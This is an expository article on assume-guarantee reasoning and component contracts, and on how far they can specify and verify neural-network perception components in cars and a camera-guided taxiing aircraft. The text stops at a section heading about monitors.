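# Assume-guarantee reasoning for modular AI systems with learned components

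## How assume-guarantee reasoning works

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a method for proving that a system behaves correctly by proving a smaller claim about each of its parts. Each claim pairs an assumption about the part's surroundings with a guarantee about what the part does while that assumption holds. When the guarantees of some parts satisfy the assumptions of the others, a short logical argument extends the claims to the whole system without analysing it all at once. Computer scientists developed the method in the 1980s for programs that run side by side and exchange data. Engineers have since applied it to cars, aircraft and robots, some of whose parts are now neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on data.

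A component, or module, is a part of the system with defined inputs and outputs. Its environment is everything it interacts with, including the other components. Its interface is the set of variables through which the component and its environment affect each other.

### Why engineers check components separately

A system's state is the list of values that all its variables have at one moment. The most direct way to verify a system is to have a program called a model checker visit every state the system can reach and look for one that breaks the requirement. This works for small systems, but the number of possible states multiplies when components run together. Ten components with 1,000 states each can have up to 10³⁰ combined states, while checking each component separately would visit 10,000 in total. This growth is called state explosion. *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic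 Systems* (2012) states the general rule that the state space grows exponentially in the number of components.

Proofs that avoid enumeration have a related problem. Many of them rely on an inductive invariant, a formula that holds at the start, stays true through every step the system can take, and implies the requirement. In a large system, the formula has to stay true through every component's steps, so it becomes long and hard to find. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, instead looked for a smaller invariant for each component, so that the smaller formulas joined by "and" form an invariant of the whole system. One of their two test cases was an industrial protocol that runs at the database company MongoDB. No existing automatic technique could handle it, but they found an invariant semi-automatically by splitting up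 the system.

However, Capucci and Myers (2026) point out in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* that a component is necessarily open to its surroundings and very unlikely to meet its specification in all of them. A speed sensor that works on a winter road will not work in a furnace. Whoever checks the sensor alone has to assume that the temperature stays in range, and somebody has to check later that it does.

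The idea of pairing a precondition with a postcondition comes from logics for sequential programs. Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, extended it to processes that communicate only through messages, specifying each process by a pair of assertions. In 1983 Cliff Jones applied it to programs that share variables. His "rely" condition limits how other programs may interfere with the variables, and his "guarantee" condition limits what the program itself does to them. In 1985 Amir Pnueli added temporal logic to this approach, with operators such as "always" and "eventually" that can express claims about systems that never stop. Broy, in *A Functional Rephrasing of the Assumption/Commitment Specification Style*, uses both "assumption/commitment" and "rely/guarantee" as names for the same style.

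The method also appeals to industry because different companies build different components. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, cite figures from 2008 showing that 63% of integration, test and verification tasks in the car industry ran late. They see contracts between components as a technical counterpart to the legal contracts between a carmaker and its suppliers. They say failures often occur because the supplier never received a full description of the conditions in which its part would have to work.

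### The triple and the basic rule

The basic claim is a triple, ⟨A, M, G⟩, where M is a component, A is an assumption about its environment and G is a guarantee. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) defines the triple as true if every system E ∥ M that satisfies A also satisfies G, where E ∥ M is M connected to an environment E. If A is simply "true", the triple means that M meets G in every environment.

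Take two components, M1 and M2, and a property P that the pair should have. The simplest rule for combining triples is this:

from ⟨A, M1, P⟩ and ⟨true, M2, A⟩, infer ⟨true, M1 ∥ M2, P⟩.

M2 ensures A on its own, and M1 needs only A to ensure P. The rule is sound, meaning that its conclusion is true whenever its premises are. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves this for communicating programs, in a version where A is itself a program and the second premise is that every behaviour of M2 is also a behaviour of A. If the combined system could violate P, some run of M1 together with M2 would end in an error. M2's part of that run would also be a behaviour of A, so M1 together with A could produce the same error, which the first premise rules out.

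The rule is also complete, meaning that if the combined system satisfies P, some assumption A makes both premises true. The proof uses M2 itself as A, but this has no practical use because checking M1 against an assumption as detailed as M2 amounts to checking the whole system. The rule saves work only when A is much simpler than M2 and still suffices for P. Ideally, A is the weakest assumption, which is the least demanding condition on the environment under which M1 satisfies P.

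In this rule, only M1 makes an assumption about its partner, and that is enough for many systems. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) uses this one-sided rule for controllers whose parts run at different speeds, on the grounds that it covers most cases of interest.

### Contracts

Triples suit a proof about one finished system. When several companies are designing parts that do not exist yet, it helps to separate the assumption and the guarantee from any particular component, and the pair (A, G) is then a contract. In *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026) compare a contract to a datasheet, which lists the conditions of use and what the buyer may expect under them.

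The standard mathematics uses sets of behaviours, where a behaviour is a complete record of the variables' values over time. *Compositional Contract Abstraction for System Design* (Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger, 2014) treats a component as the set of behaviours it allows. Connecting two components intersects their sets, because together they allow only the behaviours that both allow. A and G are also sets of behaviours. An environment E is legal for the contract if E ⊆ A. A component M implements the contract if A ∩ M ⊆ G, which is the triple ⟨A, M, G⟩ in set notation.

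Where the assumption fails, the contract leaves the component free to do anything. Adding all those behaviours to the guarantee therefore changes nothing about which components implement the contract. The result is the saturated form:

(A, G) becomes (A, G ∪ ¬A),

where ¬A stands for all behaviours outside A. This looks like bookkeeping, but the comparison of contracts goes wrong without it. The contracts (A, G) and (A, G ∪ ¬A) have exactly the same implementations, yet a test that looked only at the raw guarantees would rate the first one as stricter.

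For saturated contracts, refinement has a short definition. C′ = (A′, G′) refines C = (A, G), written C′ ≼ C, if

A′ ⊇ A and G′ ⊆ G.

A contract C′ that refines C assumes no more than C and guarantees no less. Any component that implements C′ also implements C and works in every environment that is legal for C, so it can replace a component built to C.

Composition produces the contract of two connected components from their separate contracts. Benveniste and colleagues give these formulas, again for saturated contracts:

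G = G1 ∩ G2

A = (A1 ∩ A2) ∪ ¬(G1 ∩ G2).

The composite guarantees both G1 and G2, since each component meets its own guarantee. Each component is also part of the other's environment, so C2's guarantee may already ensure part of what C1 assumes, and the outside world need not supply that part. The formula therefore defines the composite's assumption as the largest set A for which A together with G2 implies A1, and A together with G1 implies A2. This is the weakest assumption about the outside world that ensures both components' assumptions are met.

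In *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021) formalised this theory in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. They showed that the set formulas agree with the more abstract definitions in terms of environments and implementations.

### A speed sensor and a controller

For example, a car might have a speed sensor and a controller that must keep the car within the speed limit. The sensor's contract assumes a temperature between −20 and 50 °C and guarantees that the reading differs from the true speed by at most 2 km/h. The controller's contract assumes a reading with an error of at most 3 km/h and guarantees that the car stays within the limit.

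In the triples, M1 is the controller, M2 is the sensor, and A is the statement "the error is at most 3 km/h". The sensor meets A with 1 km/h to spare, but only between −20 and 50 °C, so this temperature condition replaces "true" in both the second premise and the conclusion. The argument for the rule stays the same, and the conclusion is that the car keeps the limit whenever the temperature is in that range.

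The composition formulas lead to the same place. Let T be the set of behaviours in which the temperature stays in range, E2 and E3 those in which the error stays within 2 and 3 km/h, and L those in which the car keeps the limit. The saturated guarantees are E2 ∪ ¬T for the sensor and L ∪ ¬E3 for the controller, and so the composed contract is

G = (E2 ∪ ¬T) ∩ (L ∪ ¬E3)

A = (T ∩ E3) ∪ ¬G = T ∪ (E3 ∩ ¬L).

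Within the temperature range, a behaviour in G has an error of at most 2 km/h, which is within the 3 km/h bound, so the car respects the limit. The assumption also includes E3 ∩ ¬L, the behaviours in which the reading is good but the car speeds anyway. A controller that meets its contract never produces these behaviours, so including them does no harm. But they would be unwelcome in a datasheet, and the buyer of the complete system never sees the sensor reading. Requiring the assumption to hold for every possible reading, and the guarantee for at least one, removes the reading from the formulas. The resulting contract is (T, L ∪ ¬T), which guarantees that the car keeps to the limit when the temperature is in range.

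Software can do this elimination for larger systems. The open-source tool Pacti already handled contracts in propositional logic and linear arithmetic, and Narter and colleagues extended it to a class of temporal formulas. Their example is an emergency-braking system with three components: a supervisor that issues speed commands, the vehicle that follows them to within 0.5 m/s, and a predictor of the distance left to an obstacle. The composed contract mentions neither the commands nor the vehicle's speed. For temporal formulas, Pacti sometimes can't express the exact answer, so it computes a contract that is sound but may be more cautious than necessary.

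Now suppose a new sensor comes on the market, with an error of at most 1 km/h between −30 and 60 °C. Its contract assumes less and guarantees more, so it refines the old one. The carmaker can install it without looking at the controller again. The theorem behind this, which Benveniste and colleagues call independent implementability, says that if C1 and C2 are compatible (some environment suits their composition), C1′ ≼ C1 and C2′ ≼ C2, then C1′ and C2′ are compatible too, and

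C1′ ⊗ C2′ ≼ C1 ⊗ C2,

where ⊗ stands for composition. Refining the parts refines the whole. With the set formulas the proof takes two lines. Smaller guarantees have a smaller intersection, so the composed guarantee can only shrink. Larger assumptions have a larger intersection, and the complement of a smaller guarantee is larger, so the composed assumption can only grow.

A third sensor has an error of only 0.5 km/h, but it needs a temperature between 0 and 40 °C. It is more accurate than the other two on the test bench, but it does not refine the original contract because it assumes a narrower temperature range. Below 0 °C, the car has no guarantee. A fourth sensor has an error of up to 2.5 km/h over the original temperature range. It doesn't refine the contract either, but the car would still keep the limit because the controller tolerates an error of 3 km/h. Refinement is therefore sufficient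 for a safe replacement, but sometimes stricter than necessary. When a replacement doesn't refine the original contract, the engineer has to compose the contracts again.

The theorem also lets people work in parallel. *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures* (Mazo, Compton and colleagues, 2024) uses contracts to separate the layers of a robot's control system, from mission planning down to motor torques, so the designer of one layer doesn't need to know how the others work internally.

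### When each component assumes what the other guarantees

The sensor and the controller form a physical loop, because the controller changes the speed that the sensor measures. Their contracts contain no loop, because the sensor assumes something only about temperature. Suppose, however, that the sensor is accurate only up to 130 km/h, which is also the speed limit. Then each component assumes what the other guarantees. If the contracts are plain implications, both guarantees can fail without either component breaking its contract. This happens at 150 km/h with a sensor error of 10 km/h, because both assumptions are false.

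Abadi and Lamport (1994), in *Open Systems in TLA*, give two examples that show when the conclusion is safe. One process controls a variable c, and another controls a variable d. Both variables start at 0, and each process keeps copying the other's variable into its own. In the first example, one process guarantees that c is always 0 if d is always 0, and the other guarantees that d is always 0 if c is always 0. The circular argument works here, and both variables stay at 0. The second example replaces "always 0" with "eventually 1". Each process still meets its contract, since it would copy a 1 if one ever appeared, but none ever does, so both guarantees fail.

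The difference arises because "always 0" is a safety property, which can fail only at a definite moment. One process would have to break it first, but the other would have output only 0 until then, so the first process's guarantee would still apply. "Eventually 1" has no definite moment of failure, because the 1 could always come later.

Abadi and Lamport therefore strengthen the contract. Besides the plain implication, they require that if the assumption holds for the first n states of a behaviour, the guarantee holds for the first n + 1. The circular argument then becomes an induction over time. With n = 0 the assumptions are trivially true, so both guarantees hold in the first state. Those guarantees satisfy the assumptions for that state, so both guarantees also hold in the second, and so on. In the car, one delay in the loop is enough. The sensor may respond instantly as long as good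 readings up to one moment keep the speed legal up to the next.

Capucci and Myers work with a form of the claim that has this delay built in. Their component has an internal state s, receives an input i, and produces an output that depends on the state alone. One picks a set of safe states and checks two things:

if s is safe and i satisfies the assumption, the next state is safe;

if s is safe, the output satisfies the guarantee.

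An input can affect the output only from the next step on. So if the assumption holds through a given step, the guarantee holds through the next one.

Without a delay, the assumptions must not be circular. Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026), in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, study networks in which each subsystem has its own requirement and its own assumptions about its neighbours. They draw an arrow from one subsystem to another if the first can physically violate what the second assumes about it. Meeting all the local contracts ensures the global requirement exactly when each subsystem's requirement is at least as strict as what its neighbours assume about it and the arrows contain no cycle. They rule out cycles because the one-step-longer condition places an extra demand on the controllers, and they know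 of no method that builds such controllers for temporal specifications in general.

The composition formula itself never yields the false conclusion. For two contracts that assume each other's guarantees, it correctly returns a contract whose remaining assumption is that at least one of the two guarantees holds, but that assumption still has to be proved.

### Neural networks as components

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights, arranged in layers. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of a camera image. Each layer takes the previous layer's list, forms weighted sums of its entries, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Layer k computes hₖ = σ(Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ), where h₀ is the input, Wₖ and bₖ hold the weights, and σ is the nonlinear function. A deep network has many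 layers. To set the weights, a training program compares the network's outputs with the desired answers on a collection of examples, expresses the total error as one number, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody specifies what the network should do with an input that is not among the examples.

The numbers inside the network are its activations, and a layer's latent space is the space of all its possible activation vectors. The coordinates of this space have no agreed meaning. Swapping entries 17 and 42 of hₖ, and adjusting the neighbouring weights to match, leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. Training the same network again from different random starting weights usually changes the latent space far more than such a swap does.

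Once training stops and the weights are fixed, the network is a function f. As a component, it is the set of behaviours in which the output equals f(input) at every step. Every definition and theorem above applies to it, because the proofs don't depend on how a component computes its output or where its program came from. Such a network responds within the same step, so a circular argument needs a delay somewhere else in the loop.

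Learned components make it harder to supply what the method relies on. Someone has to write down the guarantee. This takes one inequality for the speed sensor, but for a network that finds pedestrians in camera images it would take a definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixel values. Someone also has to check the guarantee for every input the assumption allows, and testing a sample of inputs does not do that. The interface variables have to keep their meaning when a component changes. A speed in km/h does, but the meaning of a latent vector generally changes when the network is retrained. Finally, whoever replaces a component has to judge the new one by refinement. Developers of neural networks usually compare average accuracy on a test set, which can rise while the error on some inputs grows past the limit the rest of the system relies on.

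## What a contract can say about a neural network

For a network that finds pedestrians in camera images, the carmaker would like a guarantee as short as the speed sensor's: if the image shows a pedestrian, the output is "pedestrian". Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, write specifications of this kind as

∀x, y: P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y),

where x is the input, y is the network's output, P is a precondition and Q is a postcondition. Q is no trouble here, since it only fixes the label. But P would have to be a formula over pixel values that is true of exactly those images that show a pedestrian. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels is a list of 1.8 million numbers, and nobody has such a formula. Anyone who had one could install it in the car and do without the network.

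Seshia and colleagues consider it very hard, if not impossible, to formally specify a task that imitates human perception. The difficulty comes from the kind of input. When a network receives distances, angles and speeds, an engineer can write P and Q in the usual way.

### Training examples as a specification

Developers have labelled examples in place of P. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), these examples are the specification of a learned component, and such a specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input.

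Training also aims at something weaker than a contract. It looks for weights w that minimise

L(w) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(w, (xᵢ, yᵢ)) + λR(w),

where ℓ measures the error on example i, m is the number of examples, and the last term penalises needlessly complicated networks. Only the average error counts, so a large error on one image can disappear among small errors on thousands of others. A contract allows no exceptions. If a network is wrong on one allowed image in 10,000, its accuracy is 99.99%, but the triple ⟨A, M, G⟩ is false, and a proof that uses it as a premise proves nothing.

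The errors are also spread unevenly. The National Academies point out that statistical learning tends to accept worse performance on rare cases to do better on common ones. Developers can give dangerous situations more weight, which moves the errors elsewhere, but training still optimizes an average.

For an input that lies between training examples, safety depends on the network giving an output that lies between the outputs for those examples. Most of the substitutes for P are attempts to state this kind of smoothness precisely.

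### Robustness around a known input

Suppose a person looks at one image x₀ and confirms that it shows a pedestrian. A sufficiently small change to the pixel values will not remove the pedestrian, so the label should stay the same. This is local robustness, and it makes an ordinary contract:

A: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε

G: the output is "pedestrian".

The term ‖x − x₀‖ is a distance between images, for example the largest change in any pixel value, and ε is the largest distance allowed. A proof of the contract covers every image within ε of x₀. The contract needs no definition of a pedestrian, because a person has already labelled x₀. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) gives this as the reason so much verification research has settled on local robustness.

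Each such contract covers very little of the input space. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, note that local specifications cover this space only sparsely and give no guarantee for inputs far from known ones. Two photographs of the same street taken a second apart will usually differ by more than a typical ε at some pixel, so a proof for one does not cover the other.

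The distance is also a poor measure of whether an input's meaning has changed. Rotating an image by a few degrees changes most of its pixels, but the image still shows the pedestrian. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives rotation as an example of a change that the usual distances fail to capture, and adds that these distances often make little sense for natural language or source code. It describes finding the right properties as one of the hardest problems in verification and the one that researchers discuss least.

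### Robustness contracts

Naik and Nuzzo (2020), in *Robustness Contracts for Scalable Verification of Neural Network-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, generalised several notions of robustness into one form of contract. In simplified notation, it is

φ_in(x, δ) → φ_out(y, ε), with y = f(x).

The input-proximity predicate φ_in is true when the input is within δ of some reference, and the output-proximity predicate φ_out is true when the output is within ε of some reference. The engineer chooses both predicates, so this form of contract suits both perception networks and networks that control a machine.

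To verify the contract, a solver searches for an input that makes φ_in true and φ_out false. If it proves there is none, the network satisfies the contract. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample. For a class of these contracts, the algorithm always reaches a correct verdict. *High-Assurance Design of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Contracts* (Nuzzo, 2021) also shows how to use the contract in a larger system. The contract bounds the perception error, and a separate analysis of the control loop checks that the system stays stable under errors of that size.

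Using predicates that measure closeness to references solves the problem of connecting a network's robustness to other contracts, but it doesn't define a pedestrian. Somebody still has to choose the references and decide how far from them the label should hold.

### Regions found by clustering

An early proposal takes the references from the training data. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, build a contract as follows. A clustering program divides labelled inputs into groups whose members lie close together and share a label. Each group defines a region with a centre c and a radius r. The hypothesis is that where examples are dense, the network has learned the task well, and every other input in the region should have the same label too. A solver called Reluplex then tries to prove

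‖x − c‖ < r ⇒ label(x) = label(c).

The contract consists of the regions where the solver succeeds. Where full safety is too strong a requirement, the solver can try to rule out one particular wrong label. For example, a traffic-light network might confuse green with yellow without causing an accident, as long as it never confuses green with red.

They tried this on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. One implementation uses 45 small networks, each with five numerical inputs, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and five outputs: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict". Starting from about 2.66 million labelled inputs, they proved 177 regions safe, 125 of them against every wrong label and 52 against specific ones. In one region, every input within 0.28 of the centre receives the output "clear of conflict", where distance is the sum of the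 absolute differences in the five rescaled inputs.

Păsăreanu and colleagues illustrate a complete proof with a car that must stop for red lights. The requirement is that if image x shows a red light, the speed reaches zero within three seconds. The braking system's contract guarantees that the speed reaches zero within three seconds if the label is "red". The requirement therefore follows only if the network labels every image of a red light "red". The region contract ensures this only for images inside the proved regions, so the requirement follows only for those images. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is conditional, and they propose runtime guards that switch the car to a safe action when an input falls outside the regions. But the requirement still contains the phrase "x shows a red light", which is as hard to define as "pedestrian". Regions can cover a useful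 part of the input space when there are five meaningful inputs, but probably not when there are 1.8 million pixel values.

Two other proposals try to supply P directly. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lets a specification refer to other networks, so P(x) could mean "a second network recognises a pedestrian in x". The proof then concerns agreement between the two networks, and any mistake in the second becomes a mistake in the specification. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) uses a simulator, since the contents of each scene it generates are known. P(x) then means "the simulator can produce x from a scene with a pedestrian", and a proof covers every image the simulator could generate, but these hardly ever include images from a real camera.

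### Robustness everywhere compares two executions

It seems natural to drop the reference image and require robustness around every input:

∀x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ label(x) = label(x′).

This seemingly small change to the formula gives global robustness, which no longer fits the contracts of the previous section, where a guarantee is a set G of permitted behaviours.

No set of input-output pairs can capture global robustness. Suppose some set G did, so that a network is robust exactly when all its pairs lie in G. A network that outputs "pedestrian" for every image is robust, so G must contain every image paired with "pedestrian". A network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image is also robust, so G must contain every image paired with "no pedestrian". G therefore contains all pairs, and every network passes, including one whose label flips when a single pixel changes.

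One execution on a nearby image is enough to show a violation of local robustness, because the reference image has a known label. Boetius and Leue explain that without a fixed reference, only a pair of inputs can be a counterexample. Properties that depend on several executions together are called hyperproperties. A local contract should therefore state the label as a constant. If it requires only the same label that the network gives the reference image x₀, checking it means comparing two executions, and a retrained network could satisfy it by giving both images the same wrong label.

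Global robustness in the form above is also too strong. Any image can be turned into any other through a series of changes smaller than ε, so if the label may not change at any step, all images must have the same label. Boetius and Leue describe two repairs. One limits how far the network's numerical scores may move, and the other adds an extra output that marks an input as one where the network is not robust. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, instead require equal labels only if the network's confidence on one of the two inputs is above a threshold κ, where confidence is the highest probability the network assigns to any label. The label may then change where confidence is low, which is desirable near the boundary between two labels. Afzal, Akshay and Gupta (2025), in *Verifying rich robustness properties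 for neural networks*, also observe that much of the work on local robustness ignores confidence.

Athavale and colleagues use self-composition to check a property of two executions. They treat two copies of the network as one larger network, whose input is the pair (x, x′) and whose output is the pair of results. A single execution of the larger network contains both executions of the original, so an existing verifier can handle it once they replace the function that computes the probabilities with a simpler over-approximation. They also use repeated checks to find the smallest κ at which a network is globally robust. The larger network is twice the size of the original, and verifying even a single copy already takes a lot of computation.

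Even so, robustness everywhere is a modest guarantee. The network that sees a pedestrian in every image still satisfies it.

### Hypercontracts

Self-composition checks one network. Using the result in an assume-guarantee proof requires a theory of contracts that allows properties of several executions. In the standard theory, a component M is a set of behaviours and satisfies a guarantee G if M ⊆ G. *Hypercontracts* (Incer, Benveniste and colleagues, 2021) instead defines a property as a set H of components, which M satisfies if M ∈ H. For global robustness, H is the set of all robust networks.

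A hypercontract is then a pair (E, I), where E is the set of permitted environments and I is the set of permitted implementations. Refinement works as before. (E′, I′) refines (E, I) if

E′ ⊇ E and I′ ⊆ I.

Composition also keeps its meaning:

(E₁, I₁) ∥ (E₂, I₂) = (E₁/I₂ ∩ E₂/I₁, I₁ ∥ I₂).

The set I₁ ∥ I₂ contains every system made by connecting an implementation of the first contract to an implementation of the second. E₁/I₂ contains the outside environments that form a permitted environment for the first contract when combined with any implementation of the second. This set is again the weakest assumption about the outside world.

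Incer and colleagues use a running example from computer security. A circuit has a public input and a secret one, and for users with low privileges the output may depend only on the public input. Detecting a leak requires comparing two runs with the same public input and different secrets. Two components of the circuit already exist, each producing the right value for some of the secrets. The researchers use these components' hypercontracts and the requirement for the whole circuit to calculate what a third component must do to prevent the leak.

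It is less clear how to carry out such calculations for neural networks. Incer and colleagues give a finite way to write down a hypercontract when a finite number of largest permitted components describes all the others. A limit on how far scores may move has infinitely many largest permitted components, because adding a constant to all the scores of a robust network gives another robust network. Hypercontracts show that the logic of refinement and composition allows contracts about robustness, but they don't help to decide which networks belong in I.

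### When an input falls outside the assumption

None of these contracts guarantees anything when its assumption is false. If no input satisfies A, every network implements the contract, which is called vacuous satisfaction. Shrinking A can only make a contract easier to prove, so a proof is little evidence of safety until somebody establishes how often A holds on the road. The confidence-based version of robustness can also be satisfied trivially, by a network whose confidence never exceeds κ.

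A thermometer can check whether the speed sensor's assumption holds. For images, an assumption about pixels is also easy to check, because a runtime monitor for the region contracts only has to measure the distance from the input to each centre. But almost every camera image would probably fall outside the regions, so the car would keep switching to its safe action. An assumption such as "daylight, on a freeway, in good weather" covers what the carmaker needs but is harder to check. Satellite positioning can confirm the freeway, but recognising fog takes a camera and, in practice, another learned component. The National Academies warn that a detector that relies on such a component will make errors too.

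New kinds of objects are harder still, because they can appear even in the conditions the system was designed for. A novelty detector compares the network's internal representation of an object with its representations of known objects, but networks tend to learn only the features that their training task requires. If a new vehicle differs from known ones in a feature that never varied in the training data, its representation may closely resemble theirs. The National Academies conclude that the validity of learned components depends on assumptions about the training data that nobody can check before deployment.

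A contract can avoid vacuity by assuming only that every pixel value lies within its normal range, which is always true. But this assumption admits so many meaningless images that, according to *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, formal analysis of a deep perception network can hardly prove anything useful. The paper's remedy involves a learned description of the input conditions.

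### Weak specifications in ordinary software

In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) agree that learned components lack specifications, but they don't think the problem is fundamentally new. Their first example is a program that captions photographs. An object detector lists what is in the image, a language model writes 500 candidate sentences, and a ranker picks the best. For one photograph the result was "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although there was no blender. The detector had reported a blender with low confidence, the language model had produced an odd sentence, and the ranker had chosen it anyway. Without a specification for each component, nobody can say which one was at fault. In a program that computes taxes, by contrast, each component's output is either right or wrong for the input it received.

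They reply that few real programs resemble the tax example. Most specifications are informal texts that cover part of the behaviour, and many components have none. In the 1990s, telephone companies found that separately developed features, such as call forwarding and call waiting, competed for the same incoming call. In a smart home, the heater, the ceiling fan and the window opener affect each other through the air in the room, and a full specification would have to include the physics of that air. Engineers divide such systems into components anyway because they can't think about everything at once, and this division usually works. They handle the remaining problems by testing the whole system, isolating components from each other, and building in rules for resolving conflicts.

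This is a good argument that engineers can build a useful system from parts without full specifications, but it is a much weaker argument for assume-guarantee reasoning, which needs premises that are true for every allowed input. Kästner and colleagues themselves point out the important difference: developers of ordinary software can in principle write a missing specification on demand and use it to decide which component is wrong, but they can't write one for "the image shows a pedestrian". Developers also treat a wrong output from ordinary software as a bug to fix, while they expect a certain number of wrong outputs from a network. Kästner and colleagues concede that measures such as accuracy do "not compose nicely".

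A weak specification can still be true and usable in a proof. For example, an engineer could guarantee that the pedestrian detector answers within 50 milliseconds and that its confidence lies between 0 and 1, without guaranteeing that it finds pedestrians.

Among these strategies, conflict rules help the most with proofs. In a self-driving car, cruise control, emergency braking and the map may each supply a speed, and a rule picks the lowest. It is easy to write and check a contract that the chosen speed is no higher than any of the supplied speeds. If a speed is safe whenever it is below some limit, the chosen speed is safe as long as at least one supplied speed is. The proof doesn't need to define a pedestrian, but it needs an argument that at least one supplied speed is safe, and this may fail if they all depend on the same camera.

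The requirement for the whole car is much easier to state than the detector's task. Seshia and colleagues write it as one line of temporal logic, which says that whenever the car is moving, its distance to any obstacle exceeds a minimum Δ. An engineer can therefore work backwards from the requirement and the controller to the perception errors that the car can tolerate, as Li, Ji and colleagues do in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*.

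## Deriving a perception network's contract from the rest of the system

An engineer can derive the network's contract by working backwards from the system's safety requirement. The engineer analyses the controller and the vehicle's physics without the network, then computes which network outputs would keep the vehicle safe. The resulting contract limits how far the network's estimate may differ from the truth, so nobody has to define a pedestrian or a lane marking in terms of pixels.

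In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to vehicles with four components connected in a loop. A camera turns the vehicle's true state and surroundings into an image, and a network estimates the state from the image. A controller turns the estimate into a command, and the vehicle's dynamics turn the command into the next true state. They call the controller and dynamics together M1, and the camera and network together M2. M1 passes true states to M2, and M2 passes estimates back.

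Proving a safety property P with the basic rule requires an assumption A about M2 that makes ⟨A, M1, P⟩ true. In 2018, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu proved contracts for regions of a network's input space but had no precise way to relate those contracts to the safety of the whole vehicle. The 2023 method starts from the vehicle and computes A.

### Computing the weakest assumption

The method models M1 as an automaton, a finite set of states connected by transitions, where each transition carries the name of an event. A trace is a sequence of such events. Păsăreanu and colleagues begin by checking M1 with perfect perception, where every estimate equals the true state. This exposes mistakes in the controller that have nothing to do with the network. They then let the estimates take any value at all and compute the weakest assumption in five steps:

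1. Connect M1 to an error automaton for P, which follows each run and enters a state called err as soon as the run violates P. Hide all events that do not cross the interface, such as the controller's commands.
2. Propagate errors backward. If a state can reach err through a hidden event or an update of the true state, mark that state as err too. The network can't stop the vehicle from moving, so it has no way to prevent these events. After this step, only estimates lead into err.
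3. Make the automaton deterministic, so that each trace leads to exactly one state. Each new state is the set of old states that M1 could be in after that trace. If the set contains err, the whole set counts as err, because the trace does not guarantee safety.
4. Complete the automaton by adding a harmless extra state, and send every missing transition there. The missing transitions stand for behaviours that M1 never shows, so the assumption doesn't need to restrict them.
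5. Remove err and every transition into it. The traces that remain are the ones the assumption allows.

Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that M1 ∥ M2 satisfies P exactly when M2 satisfies this assumption, which makes it the weakest one. They adapted the algorithm from a 2002 method for ordinary software, mainly by also propagating errors backward through updates of the true state.

The computation uses no images and no information about the network, so its result holds in fog, in unfamiliar lighting and under deliberate attack. But it establishes only one of the rule's two premises. The other, ⟨true, M2, A⟩, is that the real camera and network satisfy the assumption. The researchers consider a formal proof of this infeasible, so they use the assumption to test and monitor the network instead.

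### An aircraft that steers by camera

The case study is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network in an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to the line. An industrial partner supplied two safety properties. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line to remain on the taxiway, and its heading must stay within 35° of the line's direction because larger angles make it hard to steer back.

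In the coarsest model, the aircraft's position is left, centre or right, and its heading is left, straight or right, which gives nine combinations. The controller has three commands: go straight, turn left and turn right.

Suppose the aircraft is on the right of the taxiway and heading right. In the model, going straight takes it off the taxiway, and turning right exceeds the permitted angle, so only a left turn is safe. The controller turns left for three of the nine possible estimates, and the algorithm derives a local specification that permits exactly these three. With d for distance in metres, h for heading in degrees, and a star for true values, it is

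d\* ∈ [2.7, 8) and h\* ∈ (11.66, 35]

⇒ (d ∈ [−2.7, 2.7] and h ∈ (11.66, 35]) or (d ∈ [2.7, 8) and h ∈ [−11.67, 35]).

The network may wrongly place the aircraft in the centre as long as its heading estimate is correct, or wrongly report a straight heading as long as its position estimate is correct. Both errors are harmless because they lead to the same left turn as the correct estimate. If the aircraft is on the right but heading straight, the specification is looser and rules out only the three estimates that would trigger a right turn.

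Păsăreanu and colleagues ran the network on 11,108 images to measure how often it confuses one interval with another. They report that it recognises a position on the right 60.2% of the time and a heading to the right 51.6% of the time. They model the two errors as independent, so when the aircraft is on the right and heading to the right, both estimates are correct in only 31% of cases. The local specification tolerates some errors, so the network still satisfies it in 74% of cases. In the remaining 43 percentage points between these figures, the estimate is wrong but does not endanger the aircraft, and an ordinary accuracy test would count it as a failure.

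A local specification concerns a single moment, so engineers can test it on individual labelled images. If the camera and network satisfy all the local specifications, they also satisfy the full assumption. The researchers suggested training networks to meet these looser specifications instead of exact labels, but left this for future work.

### A monitor that sees only the estimates

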